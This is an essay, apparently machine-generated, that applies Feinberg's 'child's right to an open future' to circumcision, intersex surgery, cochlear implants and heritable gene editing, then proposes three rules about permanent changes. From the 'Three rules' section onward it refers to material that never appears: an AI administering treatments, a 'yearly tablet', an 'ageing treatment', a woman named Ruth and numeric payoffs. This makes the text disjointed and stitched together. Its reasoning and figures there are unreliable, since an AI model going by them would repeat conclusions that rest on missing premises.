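A newborn can't accept or refuse anything, so whatever adults do is her default. In his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future", the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a limit on what they may do. He argued that children have some rights "in trust", which they can't use until they are adults but which other people can violate before then. In an example quoted in *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), someone who cuts off a baby's legs violates her future right to walk, even though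 she can't walk yet.

Critics doubt that this right adds anything. In *No right to an open future*, Millum finds no compelling argument for it and says the valid claims people make in its name already follow from the child's interests or from less controversial rights. Claudia Mills has argued that parents can't keep every option open, since a child who spends her afternoons at the piano isn't spending them on gymnastics. Both criticisms are fair, but the idea is still a useful reminder to ask whether a decision could wait until the child can make it. The answer differs across four real practices.

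**Circumcision.** In 2012 the American Academy of Pediatrics concluded that the health benefits of circumcising newborn boys outweigh the risks, but are not great enough to recommend it for all of them. One important benefit, a lower risk of catching HIV from women, doesn't matter until a boy is old enough to have sex, and by then he can have a say. In *The child's right to an open future*, Darby (2013) argues that circumcising healthy boys violates Feinberg's principle. Waiting has drawbacks, because the operation is harder on an adult and some infections it helps prevent occur in infancy. For Jewish parents, circumcision on the eighth day is also a religious duty that they can't postpone. But waiting lets him make the choice himself as an adult, which matters because surgery can't fully restore a removed foreskin.

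**Intersex surgery.** Some children are born with bodies that don't fit the usual definitions of male or female. Since the 1950s, surgeons have often operated on these children in infancy to make their genitals look more typical. The surgery can reduce sensation or fertility, and it may fit the body to a sex that the child later rejects. Defenders hope to spare the child from stigma, which is a serious concern, but counselling and privacy can address some of it without removing tissue. In 2015 Malta banned such operations if they could wait until the child was able to consent. That excludes urgent surgery, such as an operation a baby needs to pass urine.

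Cochlear implants show why leaving a child as she is doesn't always keep her options open. The device turns sound into electrical signals for the hearing nerve, and a deaf child's brain learns to understand speech from these signals much more easily in the first few years. If her parents wait until she is sixteen, she can still have the operation, but she will probably never understand speech as well as she could have. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, argues more generally that delay sometimes means missing a key window.

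Some Deaf people object that cochlear implants treat deafness as a defect and draw children away from a community with its own language. Parents can answer part of this objection by also teaching the child to sign. The child can switch the device off later, but the operation may have destroyed any natural hearing she had.

**Heritable gene editing** changes an embryo in a way its descendants can inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. His justification was weak, because the girls could have avoided HIV by ordinary means, and any harmful error might pass to their children. Preventing a fatal childhood disease would be a stronger reason to edit, because a child who dies young has no future options. But parents at risk can often select an unaffected embryo instead.

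According to *Feinberg, Mills, and the child’s right to an open future*, people often cite this right as an objection to genetic engineering, but they disagree considerably about how engineering would threaten it. An edit that improved a child's reasoning might open more careers than it closed. Feinberg also thought adults should judge a child's options by her natural tendencies, but that standard gives little guidance when the edit would change those tendencies.

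### Three rules for permanent changes

The cases above suggest three rules for an architect:

1. Make the more recoverable state the default.
2. Introduce large changes in stages.
3. Require express consent before permanently changing anyone who can give it.

The rule about recoverable states works well for the edit and intersex surgery, where it favours waiting, and for cochlear implants, where it favours acting early. It doesn't settle much about the yearly tablet, because people can recover from either default. It is less comfortable to apply to the ageing treatment, because the AI would then treat healthy adults who have neither agreed nor refused.

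That verdict also assumes that people could stop in practice. *The ethics of forgoing life-sustaining treatment* lists American patients whose cases went to court because they or their families wanted to end treatment, including Karen Quinlan, who was on a ventilator, and a Mr Cinque, who refused further dialysis. If clinic staff came to see stopping the ageing treatment as a kind of suicide, people might find it equally hard to stop. A treatment is recoverable only if a person can stop it on request, without having to convince anyone.

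Staging is valuable because it lets a person learn about a treatment before committing to it. Suppose a temporary version of the edit would put Ruth to 5 units of trouble and show whether the permanent one would suit her. In the example, trying it first would be worth 55, compared with 20 for having the permanent edit straight away. But each stage needs new consent. If the AI moved her to the next stage whenever she said nothing, she could end up with a permanent change through inertia, much as automatic increases raise some people's pension contributions. Staging also works less well if the early stages alter her judgement, because a partly edited Ruth would be deciding about the rest.

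The consent rule would protect Ruth from the edit even if the AI was sure she would like it. The rule can't apply to the coma patient or someone whose heart has just stopped, so doctors should do what best preserves the patient's ability to decide later, unless the patient has already refused treatment or it would only prolong dying. Parents may consent for a young child if waiting would harm her more than acting, as with many cochlear implants, but they shouldn't make a permanent choice that she could make for herself at eighteen.

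| Case | More recoverable state | Is there time to ask? | What the rules favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit, healthy adult | Untreated | Yes | Wait for a yes |
| Ageing treatment, healthy adult | Treated | Usually | The rules conflict |
| Ageing treatment, long coma | Treated | No | Treat, and let her stop when she wakes |
| Stopped heart, wishes unknown | Alive | No | Attempt CPR unless she is already dying |
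| Circumcision of a healthy newborn | Uncircumcised | Yes, when he is older | Wait |
| Cochlear implant, deaf infant | Implanted, if she also learns to sign | No | Parents decide early |

With the ageing treatment, a person's right over his own body conflicts with the risk that he will die before exercising that right. A man of forty is unlikely to die before the AI reaches him, so his right should prevail. A woman of ninety might die within months, so the AI should try to reach her the same day. If she can answer but says nothing, the AI does not treat her under the consent rule, and she may die as a result.
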